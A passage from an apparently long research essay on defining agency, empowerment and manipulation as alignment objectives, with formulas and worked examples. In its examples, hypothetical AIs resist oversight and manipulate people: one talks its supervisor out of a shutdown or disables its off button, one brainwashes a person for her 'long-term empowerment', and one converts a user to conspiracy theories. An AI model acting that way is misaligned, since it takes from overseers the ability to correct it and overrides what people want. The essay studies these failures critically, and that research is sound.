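In the physicist Niels Bohr's example of the choice of boundary, a person's stick may count as part of her or part of her surroundings, depending on what she is doing with it. For the source of action, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues' point about which quantities to include. Abel and colleagues also argue that an observer can find a goal in anything. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C fits the goal of setting it to 20 °C. A goal that values every outcome equally is consistent with any behaviour, so behaviour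 alone never determines what something's goal is. Finally, a fixed rule that gives a different output for each input seems adaptive if any change of output counts as adapting, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency can only be measured relative to a frame. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, and admit that they have neither a mathematical definition of frames nor a formal proof. Their arguments show that several frames are possible, but "arbitrary" seems too strong. Some frames are clearly better than others for a given purpose, and they themselves suggest choosing frames by how well the frames predict or explain. The four choices also have different effects. Asking about the person with the stick instead of the person without it is asking about a different thing, which hardly makes the answer relative. The choice of what counts as a meaningful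 goal is more serious, because two people can agree on everything a thermostat does and still disagree about whether it has agency.

### Whether agency is like temperature

Temperature also depends on a choice of description, as Wentworth's example of an observer who tracks every particle shows, and this does not trouble physicists. A commenter on Demski's post made a similar point about a helium balloon. We can use either the densities of the gases or the motion of every molecule to predict that the balloon will rise, and density is not a faulty concept just because the second method works without it. On this view, agency is not a faulty concept either if it is visible only to an observer who leaves out some detail.

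Demski agreed that the account should include uncertainty, and thought the usual theory was wrong to omit it. Theorists of rational choice typically assume that they can predict all of an agent's decisions, then work out which beliefs and preferences would fit them. Demski compared this to understanding balloons atom by atom while having a separate notion of temperature, with no idea how the two connect. Another commenter suggested making the dependence on the observer precise by specifying the observer's computing power, since the same system may seem to be an agent to an observer with little computing power but not to one with plenty.

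The comparison is encouraging, but temperature stays the same under reasonable changes of description, which may not be true of agency. Suppose one physicist treats a quantity of neon as a single gas, and another distinguishes its isotopes (atoms of slightly different mass). They will assign it different entropies. For an ordinary dilute gas, though, the difference does not depend on the energy, and since 1/T = ∂S/∂E, both get the same temperature.

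Some changes of frame are also harmless for agency. The three thermometer diagrams are all true, and each shows part of one larger diagram. The thermostat and the thermostat with its designers are different systems, so different verdicts on them need not conflict. But nobody has shown that reasonable observers would generally agree about which goals are meaningful. Nor has anyone found a formula for converting one observer's answer into another's, like the one physicists have for simultaneity.

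There can still be facts about agency. jbkjr's essay denies that anything is an agent independently of an observer, and one commenter extended this to every classification. Another replied that limits on what people can know do not remove the facts. If nobody could be certain that the sky was blue, it would not follow that the sky had no colour. This seems right. Once somebody states the frame, whether the mouse would change its policy is a question with a true answer.

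So for scientific purposes the dependence looks mostly harmless, provided researchers say which frame they use. It is riskier in a training objective, because an AI under strong optimisation, unlike a gas, might exploit whatever the frame leaves out. If the designer's diagram omits the user's opinions, the AI can change them without affecting anything the designer measures.

### The brainwashed agent

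Each of these definitions still counts the woman brainwashed into wanting paperclips, the last of the six test cases, as an agent. The best way to predict what she will do is to assume that she wants paperclips. An observer who can't guess her next scheme can still expect it to produce more of them. This is why Byrnes says that she keeps her Vingean agency while losing her agency in the everyday sense. She gets round obstacles, so she and her surroundings move reliably towards a state with many paperclips. If she learns that her wire supplier now sends her string, she will change her plans, as the mouse does when the cheese moves.

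Perhaps the problem is that the diagram leaves out the brainwasher. The causal definition lets one add him. He is an agent too, because he would have used another method if she had responded differently to this one. The larger diagram shows that her goal depends on his decision, which makes the causal definition more informative than the others. Kenton and colleagues found the same kind of influence in the recommender system.

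But the chemistry teacher who wants his pupil to become a chemist would produce the same diagram, because he also adapts his methods to the pupil's responses, and the pupil's later goals depend on the teacher's decisions. The arrows show who influenced whose goals and whether the influence was intended, but not whether it came through counsel or manipulation. These definitions make good progress on one part of the everyday concept of agency, that a person's wants shape what happens through her own decisions, but they don't address the other part, how she came to have those wants.

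## Defining empowerment

The woman brainwashed into wanting paperclips may still have money, a telephone and a car. How much she could bring about with them is a separate question from how she came to want paperclips, and researchers can answer it far more exactly. Of the three concepts, empowerment has come closest to being made exact in the way temperature was. It has a formula and a unit, and in simple cases the results agree with ordinary judgement.

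### Actions as a channel

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, looked for one quantity that almost any creature would do well to increase. They noticed that high-ranking chimpanzees, rich people and good Othello players all have many moves open to them. To measure this, they borrowed an idea from telecommunications. A telephone line has a capacity, which is the most information that can get through it however cleverly the sender uses it. Klyubin and his colleagues treated the world as such a line. A person's actions are the signal she sends, and what she later observes is the signal she receives. Her empowerment is the channel capacity:

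E = max over p(a) of I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A).

A is her action, or a sequence of n actions, and S′ is what she senses n steps later. Later authors often use the state of the world instead. The world determines p(s′ | a), the chance that action a leads to result s′. As in the radio example, the mutual information is the uncertainty about the result, H(S′), minus the uncertainty that remains once her action is known, H(S′ | A). Variety in the results adds to the mutual information only if her actions account for it. The probability that she chooses action a is p(a), and "max" means trying every possible set of these probabilities and keeping the highest mutual information.

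Suppose an agent on a square grid can move one cell in any of four directions or stay still. In the middle of the grid, the five actions lead to five different cells, so the agent's one-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into a wall and have the same result as staying still, so only three results are possible and the agent's empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

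The corner also shows why empowerment is defined as a maximum. If she chose each of the five actions equally often, she would stay put three times in five, and the mutual information would be only 1.37 bits. It reaches 1.58 bits when the action probabilities make the three cells equally likely. These probabilities only serve to score her position. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress in *Empowerment* that they differ from the probabilities with which an agent seeking empowerment actually acts.

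The formula also handles unreliable actions. A two-way switch that always works gives one bit. If it misfires 10 per cent of the time, its capacity is

1 − (0.1 × log₂ (1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂ (1/0.9)) ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits,

so a small fault costs nearly half the control. A switch that misfires half the time gives nothing. One that misfires every time gives a full bit again, because anyone who knows that it is wired backwards can still get either result. That is reasonable if she knows about the wiring, but the formula gives the same number if she doesn't.

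Klyubin and colleagues sum up their advice to any creature as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." In their experiments, they calculated five-step empowerment on an endless grid, where the agent can reach 61 cells, which gives 5.93 bits. A fixed box nearby blocks some routes and lowers empowerment to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can also choose where the box ends up. If the agent can't perceive a pushable box, empowerment stays at 5.93 bits. These results did not require a rule about boxes.

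Outside such small worlds, empowerment is hard to calculate. With five possible actions there are about 95 trillion sequences of length 20, so researchers use approximations. The definition also has some odd consequences, and *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Jacob Cannell, 2022) lists several of them. An agent can raise the influence of its actions on its own senses by standing in front of a mirror. Measuring the effect on the world instead of the senses mostly fixes this. A harder problem is that some sequence of keystrokes would give anyone control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Under the formula, that money counts as within a person's reach, even though they could never work out what to type.

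### Power and attainable utility

Empowerment does not depend on whether any of the results are worth having. Alexander Turner and colleagues took a different approach in 2021, defining the power of a position as the average value someone could get from it across many possible goals:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*(s, R) − R(s)].

R is a reward function, which gives each state a value and so stands for one possible goal. V*(s, R) is the most reward that anyone pursuing that goal could collect from state s onwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts R(s) because the person gets it whatever she does next, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose she must choose one of three rooms and stay there, and each room's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. The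 best room is worth 3/4 on average, so her power is 3/4. If two of the doors are locked, it falls to 1/2. Turner and colleagues used this measure to prove that the best strategy for a wide range of goals tends to involve acquiring power, which is why many researchers expect capable AIs to seek it.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and others proposed in 2020, turns a similar quantity into a restraint on an AI. The designer picks some side goals and penalises the AI for changing its own ability to achieve them:

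R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

Here R is the AI's ordinary reward, Q_i(s, a) is how well it could achieve side goal i after taking action a, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Published versions also rescale the sum. If an action lowers one attainable score from 10 to 4 and raises another from 5 to 7, the penalty is 8λ. The penalty counts gains as well as losses, so the AI has a reason not to accumulate power.

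This penalty would have some effect on an AI that talks its supervisor out of shutting it down, since a running AI can achieve more than one that is shut down. But the penalty would be just as large if the shutdown was a mistake and the AI had honestly pointed that out. It would be close to zero if the AI gave the supervisor a passion for paperclips that made no difference to what the AI could achieve.

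Byrnes objects more generally that attainable utility preservation and related ideas treat agents as free to choose what to do, although their decisions have causes. The same could be said of empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues assume that an agent's actions do not depend on the state of the system, and describe such an agent as having "free will" (their quotation marks). The mathematics works despite this assumption, just as an engineer can calculate the capacity of a telephone line without believing that callers' words have no causes. But the assumption limits how well empowerment describes people. A woman who is too frightened to leave a house with an unlocked door has the same empowerment as one who could walk out whenever she liked.

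### Assistants that raise a person's empowerment

An AI that tries to help someone usually has to guess what she is trying to do, and it can guess wrong. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed skipping the guess. They added a person's empowerment to the AI's reward:

R = R_original + c × E_human,

where R_original covers general requirements such as not bumping into things, and c sets how much her empowerment counts. If heavy objects block a corridor, a robot could either carry her past them or clear a path. Clearing the path lets her get wherever she is going by her own actions. This is an advantage over the advisers who read the king's mind and built his bridge for him.

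Du and colleagues tested the idea on a grid where heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person, two if she started in a corner and four if she started in the centre. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see her goal. They compared this assistant with others that inferred the goal from her movements, over 100 trials with random goals. A trial failed if she did not reach her goal within 1,000 steps, and the average number of steps excludes failed trials.

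| Assistant | Person in a corner | Person in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Infers the goal, with every space a candidate | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Raises the person's empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |
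| Already knows the goal | 100%, 4.1 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |

Raising empowerment was slower but never failed. The other assistants failed when they put a block on top of the goal. The simulated person then waited beside it forever, so the assistant learned nothing new. A real person would presumably have complained, so the experiment somewhat exaggerates the weakness of guessing the person's goal. Du and colleagues also had real people steer a simulated moon lander with an AI's help. Calculating empowerment was too slow for this, so they rewarded the AI for the variety of places the lander could end up. The AI learned to steady the craft, and people landed successfully more often.

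To take this beyond small worlds, Myers, Ellis and colleagues developed a method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) that learns how strongly a person's actions influence later states, without listing the possibilities. Their assistant tries to increase that influence without reasoning about what the person intends.

An assistant's planning horizon can greatly affect how it tries to help. Cannell describes experiments by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an AI tried to keep as many states as possible within another agent's reach. It opened a door and got out of the way when its horizon was long, but with a short horizon it stood in the other agent's path to keep it out of a tunnel that offered few options. People call this second kind of help paternalism, and few who receive it would say that it empowered them.

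### Helping one person at another's expense

Someone who isn't using the assistant may also lose by it. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so that the rest of the team can't find anywhere to meet. They built a set of grid worlds that each contain a user, a bystander and an assistant, along with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each head for a goal, and when one of them reaches it, a new goal appears elsewhere. The assistant learns to maximise the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues define the harm to the bystander as

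D = J(reference) − J(learned),

where J is the bystander's empowerment added up over an episode, with later steps counting for less. The reference is an assistant that does not favour the user, for example one that acts at random.

D was above zero in 27 to 96 per cent of the randomly generated worlds, depending on the conditions. (*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives the range as 27 to 56 per cent for an assistant that maximises one person's empowerment.) The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm. These are crowded toy worlds, so the percentages are weak evidence about offices. They do show that "empower people" is an incomplete instruction, because it doesn't specify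 whose empowerment counts or how to trade one person's against another's. The size of the loss also depends on the reference assistant, so a claim of disempowerment needs a baseline.

Yang and colleagues use "effective empowerment", as they say Du and Myers did before them. This is the mutual information between a person's actions and their outcomes, calculated for the actions she actually tends to take rather than maximised over all the ways she could act. They give the example of two agents in locked rooms, and say that the one with a key has more effective empowerment even if it never chooses to leave. But a key that the agent would never use adds only to its capacity, which is the maximised version. Someone who does exactly the same thing every day has no effective empowerment, whatever her other options. An AI that maximised effective empowerment could increase hers by making her less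 sure of what she wanted, because her actions would then vary more.

### Options that nobody wants

Restoring the maximum brings back a different problem. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare two ways in which a robot could set up a person's surroundings for three steps. In one, she has a board of seven switches that do nothing useful, and at each step she can flip one or leave them all alone. That gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. In the other, she can reach any of the four goals she might have, at any of the three steps, or reach none of them. That gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment would give her the useless board and block all four goals. (The paper discloses that the AI model Claude drafted the text and carried out the derivations under the authors' direction, but anyone can check this example by hand.)

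This is the same problem as in the nail factory example. Counting options works well when most options are worth having, but stops working when an optimiser can create worthless ones. Empowerment therefore fails as a True Name even without considering manipulation.

One remedy is to count goals instead of results. In 2026 Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed the following measure of a person's power:

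I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ.

The sum runs over a list of goals she might have. C(s, g) is the probability that she would achieve goal g if she tried, optionally discounted for delay. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so reliable success counts for more. If ζ = 2, two goals she is certain to achieve give log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit, while four goals with a 50 per cent chance each give log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. The robot's helpful arrangement makes all four goals certain, so it scores 2 bits. The board of switches leaves every probability at zero, so it scores minus infinity.

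The two measures can disagree even without useless switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments in which every outcome was a possible goal. They ranked 50 states in each environment twice, once by empowerment and once by a quantity that rises with Heitzig and Potham's measure. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Heitzig and Potham's measure is closer to the everyday idea of being able to get what one wants. But somebody has to list the goals, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an AI able to influence the list could game it. They do not claim that either measure would be a safe objective on its own.

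### Influence on wants alone

None of these measures depends on which goal the person actually has. For empowerment, this follows directly from the formula. Her wants affect which actions she takes, and so they affect p(a). They do not affect p(s′ | a), such as the chance that the light comes on when she presses the switch. Because the maximum runs over every possible p(a), her own drops out. If w and w′ are any two sets of wants, then

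E(s, w) = E(s, w′),

as long as the change from one to the other leaves p(s′ | a) alone. Turner's measure averages over possible goals and Heitzig and Potham's adds them up, so replacing her goal with another leaves these unchanged too.

This independence appealed to Du and colleagues because the assistant did not have to guess what the person wanted. But it also means the measure can't detect manipulation. An AI that disables its off button lowers its supervisor's empowerment, but one that talks her out of pressing it does not, because the button still works. The woman brainwashed into wanting paperclips loses no empowerment by this measure if she keeps her money and her car. Even Bob's lie to Ahmed makes no difference, because the button works as before and Ahmed can still press it or leave it alone.

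A designer might instead measure influence in the opposite direction. Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* (2026) summarises a talk in which Abel paired empowerment with "plasticity". Roughly, empowerment is how much an agent can influence its surroundings, and plasticity is how much its surroundings can influence it. Abel formalised both with the same mathematical tool and proved that no agent can maximise both at once. The talk proposed them as possible basic properties of agents, comparable to mass and energy in physics. Manipulation works in the direction that plasticity measures, but people also need plasticity to learn, so an AI that kept a student's plasticity low would be a poor tutor.

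### Cannell's case for empowerment

Cannell argues that an AI needs only to empower people, and does not need a detailed model of what they value. He reasons that power helps with almost any long-term goal. People want different things, but more health, wealth and knowledge would help nearly all of them get what they want. Human values are also likely to change over the centuries, so an AI that fixed today's values could do great harm, whereas having more options would remain useful. He adds that even a selfish AI would need a good estimate of its own empowerment. An altruistic AI could use the same methods to estimate someone else's, and most technical objections to doing so would also apply to the selfish AI.

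The word "almost" in Cannell's title refers to an exception for short-term values. Spending money on a good dinner leaves people with fewer options, so an AI that cared only about empowerment would always prefer that they save. Cannell would have the AI learn people's short-term values directly and rely on empowerment for the long term.

He also asks whether such an AI would try to change people's minds, and answers "Yes and no." He writes that it could easily gain by using clever words to steer people towards greater empowerment, and that it might eventually want to alter their brains. He thinks such changes would probably be in their long-term interest.

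Byrnes objected in the comments that the values that differ most from empowerment are the ones that determine what kind of future people get. In his example, an AI could spend Monday gathering resources to give someone on Tuesday, or it could spend Monday brainwashing her into wanting more power, so that she gathers more resources herself for the rest of her life. He could not see how the formula would favour the first option, as people would want. Cannell replied that an AI more capable than humans could produce wealth for her more effectively than it could brainwash her into producing it.

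Under Klyubin and colleagues' original formula, the gift raises her empowerment on Tuesday and the brainwashing does not. But an AI that plans ahead would add up her empowerment over many years, as Yang and colleagues do over an episode, and the resources she gathers later would then count in favour of the brainwashing. Cannell's reply doesn't rule this out, because the AI could give her the gift and also brainwash her. If she would otherwise give the money away, changing her mind might be the easiest way to keep her total empowerment high.

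Byrnes returned to the proposal in 2026. He took Cannell to be suggesting that an AI would learn what it means not to be manipulated itself, and then extend this protection to people. Byrnes doubted this would work. An AI that wants paperclips has a simple reason to protect that goal, since there will be fewer paperclips if it stops wanting them. People are still working out what they want, and they object to manipulation partly because it interferes with that process. The AI would have no similar experience to generalise from.

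Cannell answered that Byrnes had misread him, and that the passage was about technical difficulties in defining empowerment. He agreed that an AI which sought only its own empowerment would be dangerous. He also granted the main point, that being empowered is different from being free of manipulation, and that an AI that maximised human empowerment might sometimes manipulate people because that was the best way to increase their long-term potential. In his view, every approach to alignment has to make this trade-off, as parents do with their children.

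He is right that the difficulty is not unique to empowerment, but the comparison with parents is a reason not to make empowerment the whole objective. A father might keep his daughter at school by explaining what she could do with a qualification, or by making her ashamed of her friends who left. Both methods might give her the same options at twenty. People who think it was wrong to shame her are not objecting to the number of options she has.

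## Defining manipulation by what a person ends up wanting

If people object to shaming a daughter into staying at school because of how it changes what she wants, a definition of manipulation has to measure what she wants. The obvious method is to compare what she ends up wanting with a baseline, but the hard part is choosing the baseline.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant was rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes her. Alice goes back to fast food and is truly content, although this would have horrified her when she made the original request.

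Two people could agree on how an AI changed what someone wants and still disagree about whether it did anything wrong, because they use different baselines. Suppose we can rate a woman's concern for animals from 0 to 1. Without the AI, it would be 0.25 at the end of the year. After the AI tells her some true stories about farm animals, it is 0.60. If she could reflect without time limits in ideal conditions, it would be 0.70. If the baseline is what she would have wanted without the AI, her concern is 0.35 too high and the AI has manipulated her. If the baseline is what she would want after ideal reflection, the AI has closed most of a 0.45 gap and given her good counsel.

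### What she would have wanted without the AI

In 2024 Max Harms wrote a formula based on the do-nothing baseline, as part of an attempt to define corrigibility. Let V stand for a person's values, π for the AI's policy and π₀ for a policy of doing nothing. Nobody knows her values for certain, so P(V | π) and P(V | π₀) give the probabilities of the values she might have in each case. A function called sim rates how similar the two sets of probabilities are, from 1 (identical) to 0 (no overlap), and then

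corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)).

As one possible version of sim, Harms suggests e^(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. Suppose the woman has a 20 per cent chance of coming to care strongly about animals if the AI does nothing, and a 50 per cent chance if it tells her the stories. Then

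D = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) ≈ 0.223, and sim = e^(−0.223) ≈ 0.8.

The AI loses a fifth of its score. This is a price and not a prohibition, because telling the stories would still pay if it made her empowerment more than a quarter higher than it would otherwise be. (Harms later discarded the formula after finding that his measure of empowerment could reward an AI for ruining the world. That flaw does not affect the comparison of values.)

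Harms admits he does not know how to define the difference between counsel and manipulation, and his formula penalises both. In a passage quoted in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he says the formula discourages an AI from helping people change in ways they would welcome on reflection, even by discussing the history of philosophy. Byrnes thought the problem was worse, since plain facts also change what people want.

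Harms replied that he meant to protect only terminal goals, giving a recent drive home as an example. He had planned to go through a small town, but an accident had closed the road, so he took a detour. He had wanted to reach the town only to get home, so the news changed his plan without changing how he judged outcomes. This is why he would let an AI mention the closed shop but not tell the stories about pigs. Byrnes then added a note to his post saying that his objection might be overstated.

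The reply deals with the shop but is hard to apply to the stories. Harms divides the planning mind into a model of the world, which can be true or false, and a part that judges how desirable outcomes are. The stories may change the woman's judgement, or she may always have cared about suffering and have just learned that pigs suffer more than she thought, in which case the stories are like the news about the road. The mouse experiment of Kenton and colleagues could separate a goal from the means to it because the experimenter controlled where the cheese went. Nobody knows how to run a comparable test on a person's lifelong concern.

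The do-nothing baseline also includes the influence of other people. Suppose a cult would have recruited the woman if the AI had done nothing. Protecting her would move her values away from the baseline and lower the AI's score. A reader put this objection to Harms, who agreed and added that the AI might manipulate her on behalf of the people who would otherwise have influenced her. He had already noticed a related problem. If the AI did nothing, its owner would probably replace it with another AI, which might gradually change the owner's values. The real AI would then have a reason to produce the same change.

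Harms suggests fixing this by comparing the two cases only over a short time, for example by asking what she would value if the AI froze for one minute. An AI could then build her a fortress against manipulators if she asked for one. But a short comparison misses slow changes. Suppose the AI raises her chance of caring strongly about animals from 20 to 50 per cent in thirty steps of one percentage point. Each comparison starts from wherever the last step left her, so sim stays above 0.999 at every step. Catching such changes requires the longer comparison, which means forecasting years of her life that never happen, including what everybody else would have done to her.

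### Decision models in which wants can change

Carroll and colleagues put the do-nothing baseline into a general model of decisions. The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and a fixed reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ. A policy π influences her if

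P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π₀),

which means that her cognitive states would have had different chances of unfolding as they did if the AI had been inactive.

This defines influence without saying which influence is bad. For that, someone has to choose which cognitive state scores the AI's behaviour. In one of their examples, an AI can show a man conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer, or leave him alone. He initially scores being shown them at −100, but as a believer he scores it at +100. If leaving him alone is worth nothing, and he scores each step according to his state at the time, then H steps of conspiracy theories are worth

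−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2).

The best policy is to convert him whenever there are more than two steps. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective, since each click expresses what the user wants at that moment.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found a serious fault in each.

| Objective | What the AI has to satisfy | Main fault |
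|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Her wants at each step | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final | Her wants at the end | Rewards any change she approves of afterwards |
| Initial | Her wants at the start | Can prevent her from changing her mind |
| Natural shifts | The wants she would have had at each step without the AI | Does not help her improve on those wants, and may still change them |
| Constrained | Her wants at each step, with no influence allowed | Often allows only inaction |
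| Myopic | Her present wants, ignoring the future | Still rewards influence with an immediate benefit |
| Privileged | One set of wants that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unanimous | Every set of wants she could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

The natural-shifts objective doesn't stop an AI from changing what a person wants, even though it uses the do-nothing baseline to decide what the AI should achieve. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has one ambition above all others, which is to be a poet. Left alone, he keeps the ambition and does nothing about it. An AI that serves this ambition will encourage him to write, and once he is a poet, he hates it. The AI continues to encourage him because he would still have wanted to be a poet if it had left him alone. The constrained objective does stop the AI from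 changing what a person wants, by forbidding any departure from the baseline, but in most of the paper's examples this leaves inaction as the only acceptable policy.

The unanimous objective is their own attempt to avoid deciding which influences are legitimate. A policy π is acceptable only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every cognitive state θ that she could reach,

where EU_θ is the total reward that θ leads one to expect. She may change, as long as no possible version of her would have preferred an inactive AI. But the states she could reach include those that an AI could brainwash her into. A fanatic whom she will never become can therefore veto lessons that she would be glad to have.

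Carroll and colleagues found that changing the story behind the conspiracy example, but not the mathematics, could make the influence seem desirable. For instance, the man might dislike piano practice at first and love it later, with the same scores of −100 and +100. In such cases, the correct verdict doesn't follow from the states, scores and probabilities, which affects any definition that compares wants. They doubt that anyone can give a definitive account of what is optimal when wants change. But they are cautiously optimistic about building acceptable assistants, because people manage to help one another without such an account.

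### What she would want after ideal reflection

One could compare what a person ends up wanting with what she would conclude given unlimited time and good conditions for thinking, rather than with what she would have wanted without the AI. In Byrnes's version, an AI manipulates her if it pushes her away from the conclusions of this idealised copy, and counsels her if it pushes her towards them. This baseline allows the AI to discuss philosophy with her. It also allows the AI to protect her from a cult, unless her idealised copy would have joined it.

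The best-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, which he proposed in 2004 as a goal for a powerful AI. Roughly, it is what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, as far as their wishes would then agree. By the categories in Carroll and colleagues' table, it is a privileged objective.

A commenter on Byrnes's post thought that CEV would distinguish help from manipulation if it existed, but doubted that it exists, because people have contradictory desires that might not extrapolate to anything coherent. Another commenter compared the problem to planning a short bus trip around Italy for a group of strangers. Even a translator who could read all their minds would not find a single correct itinerary, and the route would depend partly on the translator's own preferences.

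Byrnes has similar doubts about a single person. He asks whether she would go mad if she had infinite time, and how many people would arrive at true beliefs. He also cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who doubts that idealised values are well defined. There are many ways to idealise someone, such as giving her more facts, a longer life or wiser friends, and these might lead her to different values. Choosing between the results would require knowing which idealisation has authority over her.

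Checking that a person's wants are consistent cannot settle whether she was manipulated. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* gives the example of Gandhi refusing a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he foresees that he would then kill people and he doesn't want that to happen. An AI that wants paperclips would protect its goal for the same kind of reason, so both sets of wants survive reflection. The woman brainwashed into wanting paperclips might therefore reflect forever and still want them. To count the brainwashing as manipulation, we have to start her reflection from the wants she had beforehand. This is easy when the brainwashing happened on a known date, but parents, friends and advertisers have influenced most people's wants since childhood, so there is no obvious date to start from.

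Even if the result were well defined, nobody could calculate it. A designer might have to use an estimate, as Clifton (2025), in *Whose expected value?*, proposes for beliefs, which he says should match what we expect an ideal version of ourselves to believe. But an average can conceal a serious disagreement. In the invented example, 0.70 might mean a 60 per cent chance that reflection would take the woman's concern for animals to 1, and a 40 per cent chance that it would leave it at 0.25:

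0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.70.

The designer would then have to accept a 40 per cent chance that the stories had pushed her away from her own considered view.

Byrnes also doesn't know how to train an AI to care about anything so abstract. He suspects that such an AI would not be corrigible now, presumably because it would work towards the conclusions of an imagined person and could overrule the actual one.

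### The verdict of many future selves

If a person could reach different conclusions on reflection, one could consult all the people she might become. The Alignment Research Center's report on eliciting latent knowledge, or getting an AI to reveal what it knows, covers this idea in an appendix called "Avoiding subtle manipulation". A commenter on Byrnes's post explained the proposal but expressed low confidence in their interpretation.

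On the commenter's reading, the AI considers the future selves that would result from every action open to it, and takes an action only if they approve of it on the whole. Approval from just the self that results from the action would not be enough, because the AI could brainwash the person into approving. The future selves can question an AI that answers honestly whenever the question has a clear answer. The person also decides, one step at a time, who counts as her next self, and can choose somebody she trusts more, such as an aligned AI.

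The report's example is an advertisement for paperclips so persuasive that anyone who sees it will be delighted to have seen it. But most of a person's possible future selves have not seen it, and they can learn that the world would be full of paperclips if they had. Almost all of them hate this outcome, so the AI does not show her the advertisement.

It is harder to say what the AI should do when no result is obviously terrible. Suppose it has a long list of experiences that would change how much weight she gives to cats compared with dogs. Her first experience moves her by 1/2, her second by 1/4 and her t-th by 1/2^t, towards cats (+) or dogs (−). If she has three experiences that favour cats and then three that favour dogs, she moves by

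1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 − 1/16 − 1/32 − 1/64 ≈ +0.77.

If the three dog experiences come first, her view moves by −0.77 instead. An AI could therefore determine her view just by choosing the order. This is also a problem for ideal reflection, because even a person who considers everything has to consider it in some order.

Considering her possible future selves avoids this problem if the two directions are equally likely. After two experiences, she could have moved by −0.75, −0.25, +0.25 or +0.75, each with a one in four chance. After t experiences there are 2^t equally likely positions, spaced evenly on both sides of her starting point, and in the long run they fill the range from −1 to +1. Their mean and median are zero. Most reasonable ways of combining the future selves' views therefore leave her where she started, and the AI gains little by choosing the order.

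The answer is less clear when the experiences are not balanced. Suppose a single experience would move her by 1 towards cats, and nothing would move her towards dogs. If futures in which she has this experience get a total weight of p, the average change is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

Giving equal weight to having the experience and never having it moves what she wants halfway towards what she would want after the experience. The weight on having the experience, p, should perhaps be smaller if the AI could create the experience only by doing something complicated and strange, and larger if the AI would have to do something strange to shield her from it. The same uncertainty arises in the invented example, where her concern for animals is 0.25 if she never hears the stories and 0.60 if she does. Equal weights give an average of 0.425, while a weight of 0.9 on hearing the stories gives 0.565.

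Applying this baseline requires a weight for everything the AI might do and a rule for combining the verdicts. The commenter suggests ignoring future selves who have crazy beliefs or became who they are through a process that was clearly not fine. That is sensible, but it requires a judgement about which processes are fine, which is much of what a definition of manipulation should provide. Another commenter, who wants to derive CEV from many possible futures, acknowledges that the approach is circular, because her values determine which futures count and those futures determine her values. This commenter hopes that the two will settle into agreement. They might, but they could do so in several different ways.

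The commenter who explained the report's proposal expects it to fail with extremely intelligent AIs if people only defer to future humans. The commenter thinks it might still work in practice, because people could hand the decision to an aligned AI before AIs become that intelligent. The commenter also recalled that Lukas Finnveden, who had thought about the proposal further, came to believe the problem was harder and the appendix's sketch would not be enough.

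### Changes that she would defer to

If shame and explanation leave the daughter with the same wish to stay at school, neither the do-nothing baseline nor ideal reflection can distinguish them, because each depends only on what she ends up wanting. Abram Demski's *Legitimate Deliberation* is about how an opinion forms. It starts from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, according to which people should defer to their own future opinions.

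Demski first defines what it is to endorse somebody else's opinion. In the notation of *Legitimate Deliberation*, one person endorses another's opinion about a claim x if

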